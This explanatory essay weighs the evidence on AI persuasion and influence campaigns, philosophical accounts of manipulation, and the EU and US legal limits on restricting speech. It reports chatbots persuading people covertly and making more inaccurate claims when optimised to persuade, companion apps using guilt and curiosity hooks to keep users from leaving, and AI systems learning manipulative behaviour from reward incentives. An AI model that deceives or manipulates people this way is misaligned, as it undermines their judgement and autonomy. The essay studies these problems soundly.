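# Whether defending populations against AI manipulation requires restricting speech

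## How AI influence campaigns work and how much they move people

An AI influence campaign is an organised attempt to change what people believe, feel or do using AI-generated text, images or conversation. Most of the AI systems involved are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write fluently on almost any subject and reply to whatever a person types. Parties, governments, companies and covert operators ran influence campaigns long before these models existed, but they were limited by the need for people to write each post and reply. A language model does that work very cheaply. People disagree about whether a society can protect its members from such campaigns without restricting speech, which here means anyone other than the listener blocking a message, penalising it or reducing its reach. The answer depends partly on how the campaigns work and how much they move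 people, since strong restrictions would be hard to justify if the threat were weak.

### Private conversations and public crowds

AI persuasion means a change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or choices caused by text, images or conversation an AI produced. It can happen in private, when a chatbot exchanges messages with one person, learns that person's objections from the replies, and answers them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, describe how the channels for this already exist. Political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, volunteers on texting platforms hold two-way conversations with voters, and hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

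AI influence campaigns can also work in public, where software runs many accounts that post, reply and like, so that readers see what looks like a crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines the most developed version, the AI swarm, by five features. The accounts keep lasting identities and memories. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's responses. They run with minimal human oversight, and they can operate across several platforms.

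Older botnets, networks of fake accounts run by one operator, posted the same message from many accounts to inflate its engagement figures, so that the platform's ranking algorithm would show it more widely. Operators scheduled the posts by hand and followed rigid scripts. The repetition exposed the accounts, because detectors look for activity too similar to be independent. In an AI swarm, each account can have its own slang, photograph and posting rhythm, which removes that similarity. One operator could in principle run thousands of personas. The software would map who talks to whom, find the communities most open to a message, write a version for each, track which versions drew a response and reuse the successful ones across the accounts.

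The argument centres on false consensus. People often adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, and a crowd's judgement is informative only if its members judge independently. Ten thousand accounts under one operator look to a reader like ten thousand opinions, though they carry the information of only one. Schroeder and colleagues write that a swarm could also harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life, or fill the web with fabricated chatter that later language models absorb in training. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network already seems to do the latter by duplicating articles across hundreds of domains that few humans visit.

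This argument, which 22 authors made in a policy article in *Science*, is based on capabilities. The components of a swarm exist, but the authors present the harms as conditional on platform design and business incentives, and they offer no measurement of a swarm changing opinion in a population. Researchers have measured persuasion in private conversations in considerable detail.

### What happens when a chatbot argues with someone

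Most of the experiments share a design. A participant rates agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and rates the statement again. The researchers compare the result with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that the average rating ended 10 points higher than in the control group, as if a typical person had moved from 45 to 55. It does not mean that one person in ten changed sides or that vote share would shift by 10 points. The same average could come from everyone shifting a little or from a few people shifting a lot, and someone who moves from 15 to 25 is still opposed.

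*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes, and leading commercial models moved attitudes by roughly 9 to 12 points. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word written message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another, which puts the effect of the written message at about 7 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their samples were smaller, so they could more easily have missed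 a difference of a few points, but they also studied a different country, the United States, and different issues.

The British team tested what makes a model more persuasive. Size helped modestly, with ten times the computing power in training associated with about 1.6 extra points. What developers do to a model after that first training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of presumably equal size differed by 3.5 points. To train for persuasion directly, the researchers taught a second model, on 56,283 conversations, to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points on average to models that anyone can download. It raised a small one, Llama3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An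 operator with modest equipment can therefore get close to commercial performance without being subject to a commercial developer's safeguards.

Giving the model a participant's initial views, or in some versions details such as age, gender and party, added only 0.4 points on average to its persuasive effect, and never more than one.

So far, the evidence suggests that AI persuades people more through facts, or claims that sound like facts, than through the emotional steering many people expect. Emotional steering means deliberately raising or lowering feelings such as anger, fear or attachment to change what people think or do. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions for the model. Telling it to supply facts and evidence shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (tying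 the position to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing) did worse than the basic instruction to persuade. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. However, none of the eight instructions directly told the model to frighten or enrage people, so the comparison leaves the crudest kind of emotional steering largely untested.

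Automated fact-checking, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the most persuasive settings tended to be the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among those who began opposed; nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate, against 16% in the average condition. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of pressing models for more claims, since telling one model to fabricate evidence made it no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, adds in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Removing every false statement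 would leave most of the persuasive material, which looks like ordinary political argument sentence by sentence.

### Voters and debaters

Persuading people to choose a candidate is different from persuading them to agree with a policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments conducted around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. The Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants and the Polish one 2,118. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers had described the AI to them as neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards.

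*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that chatbots shifted Americans' candidate preferences by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that roughly a third of the shift remained after a month. People who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Rand told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect", but it is large compared with the effect of political advertising, which on a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

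Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were that day, a measure closer to what campaigns care about. In the United States, participants who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. The equivalent gap was 8.4 points for Mark Carney in Canada and 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, so it overstates what either would achieve alone. Among participants who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, the share choosing Harris was 2.1 points higher after the conversation than before.

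Facts mattered here too, though less uniformly. In Canada, a chatbot that argued for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised his vote by 7.2 points when it could use evidence and by 2.5 when it was forbidden to. The same ban made no significant difference for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. When the team had language models code the American conversations for 27 persuasive strategies, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, and emotional appeals were rarer and less effective. The chatbots had instructions to be positive and respectful, so this too is weak evidence of what a system would do if its operator wanted people furious. They were also told to stay factual but did not always do so, and in all three countries they made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones.

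Persuading someone is harder in a debate, because they have a side to defend. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, put 900 people into 600 short debates on American political and social questions, some against another person and some against GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, education, ethnicity, job status and party. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's view were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64% of the time. Without the details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people.

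In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error in this experiment. The difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). Many readers had taken the experiment as proof that AI excels at targeting individuals, and the correction weakens that reading. The comparison with humans stands, but the experiment no longer shows that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Its result is now closer to the small effect of personalisation in the British studies.

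### Newer models, and better opponents

More recent systems persuade somewhat more than earlier ones, but the gain is smaller than their progress in other areas might suggest. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, on 1,500 UK adults (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). With no label or disclosure, the model moved participants by 12.6 points across 60 issues. The researchers had picked these issues because earlier chatbots had changed people's views on them relatively easily.

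Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 moved attitudes by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and could win up to £1,000. Coaching them on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

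The AI's advantage over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers held the models to the debaters' message length and typing speed, about 50 words every minute and a half. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. GPT-4 in the Salvi debates had instructions to write one or two sentences per stage, which may help explain its modest results. Participants' sense of whether their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so their judgment offered little protection against bad information.

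The AI also outperformed humans at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years raised them by less than 7 pence. But when the team contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The team also found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

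### What real campaigns have achieved

The best-known measurement of a real operation, by contrast, found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Eady and colleagues' 2023 study, as reported by Schroeder and colleagues, examined the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that used fake American accounts to post heavily on Twitter during the 2016 US election. The study also found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content.

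In explaining this, Schroeder and colleagues emphasise that an operation in which people write everything is slow and expensive, and they expect AI to lift those limits. They also point out that the agency wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss. But the concentration of the audience is a problem of distribution. Cheaper and better prose does not by itself put a post in front of someone who would never have followed the account. A swarm that could infiltrate many separate communities might solve that problem, but that claim needs evidence more than any other part of the swarm argument.

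Influence campaigns already use AI. Deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images, audio or video, appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. By 2026, some political campaigns and covert operators had reportedly begun using chatbots to exchange text messages with voters and the wider public. Hackenburg and colleagues cite three sources as signs of this practice: a July 2026 NPR report on campaign texting, a vendor's case study from a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and the AI company Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. These sources don't establish the practice's reach or effect, and the vendor has an incentive to present its own product favorably. The study of the 2016 Twitter campaign appeared some six years after the vote, so a comparable measurement for the November 2026 US midterms may be years away.

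### From a paid conversation to an electorate

Participants in these experiments have agreed to take part, are paid, and must exchange at least two rounds of messages. Most stay longer than that, which suggests real interest, but they have no feed to scroll, no rival campaign competing for their attention, and no reason to wonder who sent the chatbot. A voter who gets an unexpected political text can delete it. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this difference as perhaps the most important limit on their 2025 results, because long, dense conversations persuade best and may be the hardest kind to bring about outside a survey.

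How far AI persuasion shifts an electorate depends heavily on how many people it reaches. The average shift across the electorate is the share of voters reached multiplied by the average shift among those voters. As a rough illustration, not an estimate, if conversations like those in the laboratory reached 1% of voters and moved them by 12 points, the electorate would move by 0.12 points, and by about 0.02 points several months later if the effects faded as they did in the 2026 follow-up. If the conversations reached half of all voters, the initial shift would be 6 points. Plausible reach varies far more than persuasiveness does between a good chatbot and a mediocre one.

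Other differences between experiments and real campaigns could make AI influence matter less or more in practice. Opponents can run chatbots too, and the opposing effects may partly cancel. Suspicion also makes people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in arguing against respondents' economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. On the other side, a very small average shift can decide a very close race, and real users return to the same chatbot for months, while almost every experiment tests one conversation. Nobody yet knows whether repetition sustains the effect or adds to it.

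Randomized experiments establish that conversation with a current model causes willing adults to change their stated views on policies and candidates. The change is larger than skilled humans produce in the same text format, and a small part of it can last for months. The experiments do not show that AI has swung an election or could easily do so. They provide even less evidence about swarms. A post in a feed is more like a static message than a dialogue, so each exposure might have a weaker effect. But a swarm would work through repetition and apparent agreement among many voices, and none of these studies varied either.

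Laboratory conditions most closely resemble everyday life when people choose to ask a chatbot about politics. No campaign has to win their attention, and no fake account is involved. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that influence in that setting could pass to the companies that build and control the models, which decide what positions their systems will argue for.

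## What separates manipulation from persuasion

A chatbot that changes someone's mind has not necessarily done anything wrong, since doctors, teachers and friends change people's minds too. Critics of AI persuasion usually object to manipulation, which here means influence that works by hiding its purpose or bypassing the person's judgement rather than by offering reasons openly. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, and the choice between them affects policy because regulators and platforms would look for different things under each one.

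Four cases show where the definitions differ. A charity shows an accurate film about a famine, and viewers cry. A chatbot, instructed to conceal its goal, argues for a policy using only true facts. One operator runs a thousand AI accounts, each posing as a sincere citizen and posting a different true sentence. A companion app, which offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, pleads with its user to stay when the user says goodbye.

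### Hidden influence, bypassed reason, trickery and pressure

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the person is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. By this definition the truthful chatbot is manipulative, because its users can check each fact but don't know it is an advocate, so they have no reason to ask what it left out. The election experiments described earlier came close to this case, since participants learned only afterwards that the chatbot had instructions to favour one candidate. The thousand accounts are also manipulative, because they hide the fact that one operator runs them all. The charity film is not manipulative, since everyone knows the charity wants donations.

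The companion app is harder to classify, because the user can see the plea and knows what it asks for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, raises the same difficulty about nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative even though the target is almost certain to notice them. Some philosophers reply that a manipulator needs to hide only the real intention. That would cover an app that says it needs the user while its owner wants advertising revenue, but not a teenager who openly nags a parent for a phone.

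Other theories hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. On a strict reading, this means producing behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising to work, and none of the four cases does that. A looser reading covers any influence other than rational argument, so the tearful film counts as manipulation, but so does dressing up for a job interview. Massimo Renzo's view falls between these readings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a manipulator uses a person's ability to reason to undermine their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. The thousand accounts fit this well, because someone who sees a thousand strangers agree has some reason to take their view seriously, and the operator exploits that sensible inference.

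The philosopher Robert Noggle at first described manipulation as trickery. On this account, a manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, draw their attention to something irrelevant, or provoke an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. True sentences can therefore trick people. The thousand accounts create a false belief about how many people agree, and the chatbot lets its users believe that nobody chose its facts to favour one side. A companion app that claims to need its user invites guilt over an injury that, as far as anyone can show, the software does not suffer. The film is not manipulative by this standard if the famine is as terrible as it looks.

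Trickery does not explain open nagging, so other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure, in which the manipulator penalizes refusal, for example by sulking or disapproving, but stops short of coercion. Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) that each theory captures only some of the clear cases. In 2025 he proposed that both trickery and pressure work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets people to do what they themselves judge to be the worse option, such as staying up because of an app's pleading messages after deciding to go to bed. Philosophers have not settled whether all manipulative pressure works that way. Shlomo Cohen denies that any strict definition is possible, and thinks cases only resemble typical manipulation to varying degrees.

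| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason (strict) | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate charity film | No | No | No, if the sadness suits the facts | No |
| Truthful chatbot with a concealed goal | Yes | No | Yes, if users take it to be impartial | No |
| A thousand AI accounts | Yes | No | Yes | Only if disagreeing starts to feel costly |
| Pleading companion app | Only if a hidden motive is enough | No | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted | Yes |

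Every sentence from the truthful chatbot and the thousand accounts would look fine if an honest speaker had written it. The fault lies in facts about the speakers: what the operator told the chatbot to achieve, and how many independent speakers are behind the accounts. Defining manipulation as hidden purpose or bypassed judgement covers both cases. It also covers the companion app, if bypassing people's judgement includes getting them to act against a decision they have already made.

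### AI systems that nobody told to manipulate

Most of these theories assume a manipulator with intentions, but an AI system may learn manipulative behaviour without anyone intending it, by imitating manipulative writing in its training data or because training rewarded it for approval, clicks or viewing time. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, divide the concept of manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

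A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of the causes that run from the system's actions to its reward. If one route passes through a change in the user, such as a stronger habit of watching, the system has an incentive to bring about that change. Intent separates systems that act on such incentives reliably from those that do so by chance. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system, without implying consciousness, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. One sign would be that it changes tactics when the old ones stop working on the user. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm, on one proposal, means the person ends up worse off than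 if the system had not acted.

Incentive, intent, covertness and harm are all hard to measure. A system can have an incentive and never learn to act on it. Asking people whether a system tried to change their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires estimating how someone would have changed anyway, and people change all the time, often for the better, as when they read the news. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends incentive, intent and covertness as a guide to what the law should call "purposefully manipulative", but treats covertness as a proxy that sometimes misleads.

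A case can also have some of the four properties and lack others. The truthful chatbot hides its explicit instruction to persuade, but it may do no harm if its facts lead the user to a better-informed opinion. The companion app's plea is open, but outsiders can't see whether the company trained the chatbot to keep people talking. Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, defines manipulation by carelessness instead of intention. On this account, a manipulator disregards whether a method of influence shows people any reasons. That description fits a system trained only to hold attention, because such training doesn't distinguish good reasons from other effective ways to keep people engaged.

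Some recent work on chatbots still treats concealment as central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and measures its effect by changes in users' beliefs. Experiments on ordinary persuasion also measure belief change, so such a change is evidence of manipulation only when the objective is hidden.

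### Emotional steering

Emotional appeals can be manipulative, but not merely because they are emotional. Graphic pictures of smoking's effects on the body frighten smokers, and people who invoke the Golden Rule ask others to imagine being on the receiving end of their own actions. Feelings like these can help someone judge well. Fear of a real danger directs attention to it, and a viewer who feels nothing during a charity's film about a famine has arguably missed something. On Noggle's trickery account, the test is whether the emotion suits the facts. If the charity had presented actors as victims, the film could have drawn the same tears by deception. Calm prose can also deceive, and the chatbots in the persuasion experiments moved people mostly with factual claims.

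*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on steering emotions that altered what 689,003 Facebook users saw for one week in January 2012. For some users, the software left out between 10% and 90% of friends' posts that contained a positive word. For others it left out posts with a negative word, and control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand than the control group, and slightly more negative ones. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest difference between groups was 0.02 standard deviations, a fiftieth of the typical spread between users, which is far too little to notice in any one person. The experiment measured emotion by counting words, which are only a rough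 guide to what people feel.

The experiment became controversial because Facebook relied on its general data policy for consent instead of asking the users. The journal's editor-in-chief wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that the data collection may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out. Yet every post in the altered feeds came from the users' own friends. If this was manipulation, it lay in the secret selection of posts, which nobody could have detected by reading them.

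Companion apps steer feelings more directly. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps. They held 200 short conversations with each app, ended each one by saying goodbye, and recorded the reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote most of the user's side, and two of the researchers classified the replies. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic the researchers considered manipulative, such as guilt about leaving too soon, a hint at something the user would miss, or a role-played grab at the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, used none in the test.

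The contrast with Flourish suggests that developers can avoid the behaviour, but it does not show that the other companies trained their chatbots to plead. On three of the apps, the researchers talked with popular characters. Users create many such characters, so some of the pleading may have come from how users wrote them.

To measure the effect, the team had 1,161 people talk with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six randomly assigned replies, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. After a neutral farewell, they stayed 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted "to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed 42 seconds when it claimed to exist solely for the user, and 63 seconds when it role-played a grab.

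Curiosity helped explain why the "one more thing" reply worked, and anger helped explain the extra messages across all the tactics. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The team also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. This resembles Noggle's account of pressure, in which people act against their own decision, although politeness or the habits of a paid study may also have kept them typing. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long attachment.

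In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated the app. They judged every tactic more manipulative than a neutral farewell. But the curiosity hook, which had kept people longest, made them no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. Customer annoyance would therefore deter companies from using the clumsier tactics but not the curiosity hook. These results all concern time spent in an app and don't show that the same tactics would change anyone's political views.

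### What a rule would have to judge

If manipulation lies in concealment, coordination or false identity, a rule can address it without anyone judging the message. An investigator can ask who runs an account, how many others the same operator runs, and what instructions a chatbot received. The answers do not depend on whether the posts favour or oppose a tax cut. Concealment alone is too broad a test, though, because it would also cover a dissident who writes under a pseudonym but argues openly and for an obvious purpose.

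If manipulation lies in the effect of a message's content on people's feelings, someone has to decide which feelings are warranted. That is easy for the famine film but much harder for a video meant to make people angry about a war or immigration, because how angry people ought to be is part of the political dispute. An official who rules that the anger is excessive takes a side in that dispute. The companion app is an intermediate case. A law could require apps to let users go at the first request without judging anyone's opinions, but someone would still have to read the app's reply to tell a plea from a polite goodbye.

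The European Union drew a legal line in Article 5 of its AI Act, which bans supplying or using AI that relies on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", or on subliminal ones that people do not consciously notice. The technique must have the objective or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". A separate clause bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

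In non-binding guidelines issued in February 2025, the European Commission interprets the techniques fairly broadly. It includes influence that people notice but cannot resist, and manipulation that a system learned without any human intending it. It also notes that, under EU consumer law, even accurate information can mislead because of how a company presents it. Both the pleading app and the truthful chatbot might therefore meet this part of the test. But the ban applies only if all its conditions are met, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret it narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

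Most of the hard cases don't meet the ban's harm requirement. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, sometimes compounded by broader harm to society, and they give less weight to effects that are brief and reversible. A companion app that makes users dependent and contributes to suicidal behaviour could fall under the ban, but one that delays a goodbye by 80 seconds almost certainly would not. A voter persuaded by a covert chatbot has usually lost no money and suffered no injury. The guidelines do mention elections as a setting where serious harm is likely, so a regulator could try to apply the ban there, but they don't establish that a distorted vote is enough to meet the requirement.

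Other campaigns fall outside the ban. The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which could exempt a covert campaign by a state's own security services. It also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, and Recital 29 of the Act states that common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban also does not cover people who run fake accounts by hand, even if they use the same techniques.

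Article 5 requires authorities to judge a technique's effect on people, not whether an opinion is acceptable, usually by asking whether the technique would impair the decision of an average member of the targeted group. Proof of concealment may not settle that question. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and his co-authors, argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs separate evidence. Regulators have had little practice weighing such evidence. The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

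## What counts as restricting speech, and the argument that defence requires it

The EU's ban on manipulative AI penalises some messages, so it restricts speech on any definition. Most other defences against AI influence are harder to classify, partly because people use "censorship" to mean four different things.

Suppose an AI-run account posts that a city's tap water is contaminated. A legislature could outlaw such posts and fine whoever runs the account. A platform could delete the post under its own rules, even if no law required it to, or leave the post up but show it to almost nobody, which users call shadow banning. Or one reader could install a filter that hides posts from AI accounts, while everyone else still sees them.

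The ban, the deletion and the reduced reach all restrict speech because someone other than the listener imposes them. A filter that readers choose for themselves does not restrict speech, but one that a company switches on for everybody and makes hard to turn off works much like reduced reach. Censorship is the narrower act of restricting a message because of its content, using a power that speaker and listener cannot readily escape. A national ban on the tap-water claim is censorship by this definition, while a small forum's deletion of it is not, because the poster can go elsewhere. Deletion by the one platform that nearly everybody in the city reads falls somewhere in between.

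American states have passed opposing laws on platform moderation. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, describes how Florida forbade large platforms to ban a candidate for office for more than 14 days, or to shadow-ban posts by or about candidates. Texas forbade them to "censor" users for their viewpoint, while California and New York passed laws that push platforms to moderate more. Florida and Texas treated private moderation as censorship, while the platforms saw the state laws as the restriction on speech because they dictated what a private company had to carry.

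### Five questions to ask of any measure

The name of a measure is a poor guide to what it does to speech. Five questions are more useful:

1. Who decides? People can vote out a legislature and appeal to a court, but they have little say over a company's rules beyond leaving.
2. Is the trigger content or conduct? A rule against false claims about tap water needs someone to judge the claim. A rule against running a thousand accounts under invented names does not.
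3. Is the message still available to someone who looks for it?
4. Can the listener undo the measure, easily and without asking permission?
5. Who bears the errors? A false positive silences a real person, while a missed fake leaves the audience exposed.

| | State ban | Platform removal | Reduced reach | Listener's own filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Legislature and courts | Company | Company, through its ranking software | Listener |
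| Trigger | Usually content | Content or conduct | Content or conduct | Whatever the listener picks |
| Still available? | Not lawfully | On other sites | Yes, but hard to find | Yes |
| Can the listener undo it? | No | Only by looking elsewhere | Rarely, and few know it happened | Yes |
| Who bears the errors | Speakers and their whole audience | Speakers and that platform's users | Speakers, who may never find out | Mostly the listener |

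A measure can pass some of these tests and still do damage, for example if people have to expose themselves to opt out of it. In the 1960s, the US Post Office withheld mail from abroad that it classed as communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The mail was still available and the addressee could lift the restriction, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), partly because people in sensitive jobs would be afraid to send the card.

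Restrictions also hit people whom nobody meant to target. Between October 2020 and June 2021, the US Justice Department seized 152 web domains that it said Iran was using for influence operations. Several seem to have belonged to Iranian dissidents, refugees and religious minorities, according to Chauvin (2025), in *Foreign Influence and the Immorality of Censorship*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Automated detection would multiply such mistakes. Suppose a platform has 100 million real accounts and 5 million fake ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts. The platform would remove 4.5 million fake accounts and 1 million real ones, so nearly one in five removals would be a mistake.

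### What American law allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits governments, not companies. When a law depends on what a message says, courts call it content-based and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests". Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, write that laws rarely survive this test. A California law against election deepfakes failed it in 2025.

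A content-neutral law, such as a cap on how many posts any account may send in an hour, faces an easier test. The government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to the message, does not burden much more speech than necessary, and leaves people other good ways to communicate. Governments can still lose. DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026) reports that a federal court stopped Virginia from capping minors' daily time on social media, even though the state said it was concerned with time and not with any opinion. A law requiring everyone to post under a real name would also be hard to defend, because the Supreme Court has long protected anonymous political leaflets, but a law against one operator posing as ten thousand people would leave ordinary anonymity alone.

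Governments can also require speakers to disclose information, and judges review these requirements under one of three tests. Strict scrutiny is the default. If the disclosure counts as commercial speech, roughly speech connected with selling something, a court may use the middle test, from *Central Hudson*, under which the rule must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. Under the most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, governments may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

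An appeals court is now considering which test applies to AI companies. California requires developers to publish summaries of the data they train their models on, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, finding that it probably regulated commercial speech because the summaries help people choose between models. But he used the middle test instead of the lenient one, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The Knight Institute filed a brief supporting transparency in the appeal (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). In Colorado, a federal judge did block a state law's requirement that social media companies tell minors about the health effects of their products, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports.

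Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are making an unstated distinction between disclosures that explain how a product works and disclosures that make a company criticise itself. If they are right, a rule requiring a notice that an AI wrote a message is more likely to survive in court than a rule requiring a notice that the message is manipulative.

Listeners have their own right to receive information, which *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, traces through eight Supreme Court decisions, including *Lamont*. Listeners have this right even if the speaker has no right to speak, which matters for foreign propaganda and perhaps for machines. The right still leaves room for disclosure requirements, and in *Meese v. Keene* (1987) the Court let the government require people who distribute material for foreign powers to label it. An American government can therefore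 make a foreign propagandist identify itself, but it will struggle to keep the propaganda from a willing reader. In January 2025, the Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. It relied on the risk to Americans' data, although fear of propaganda had helped to motivate Congress.

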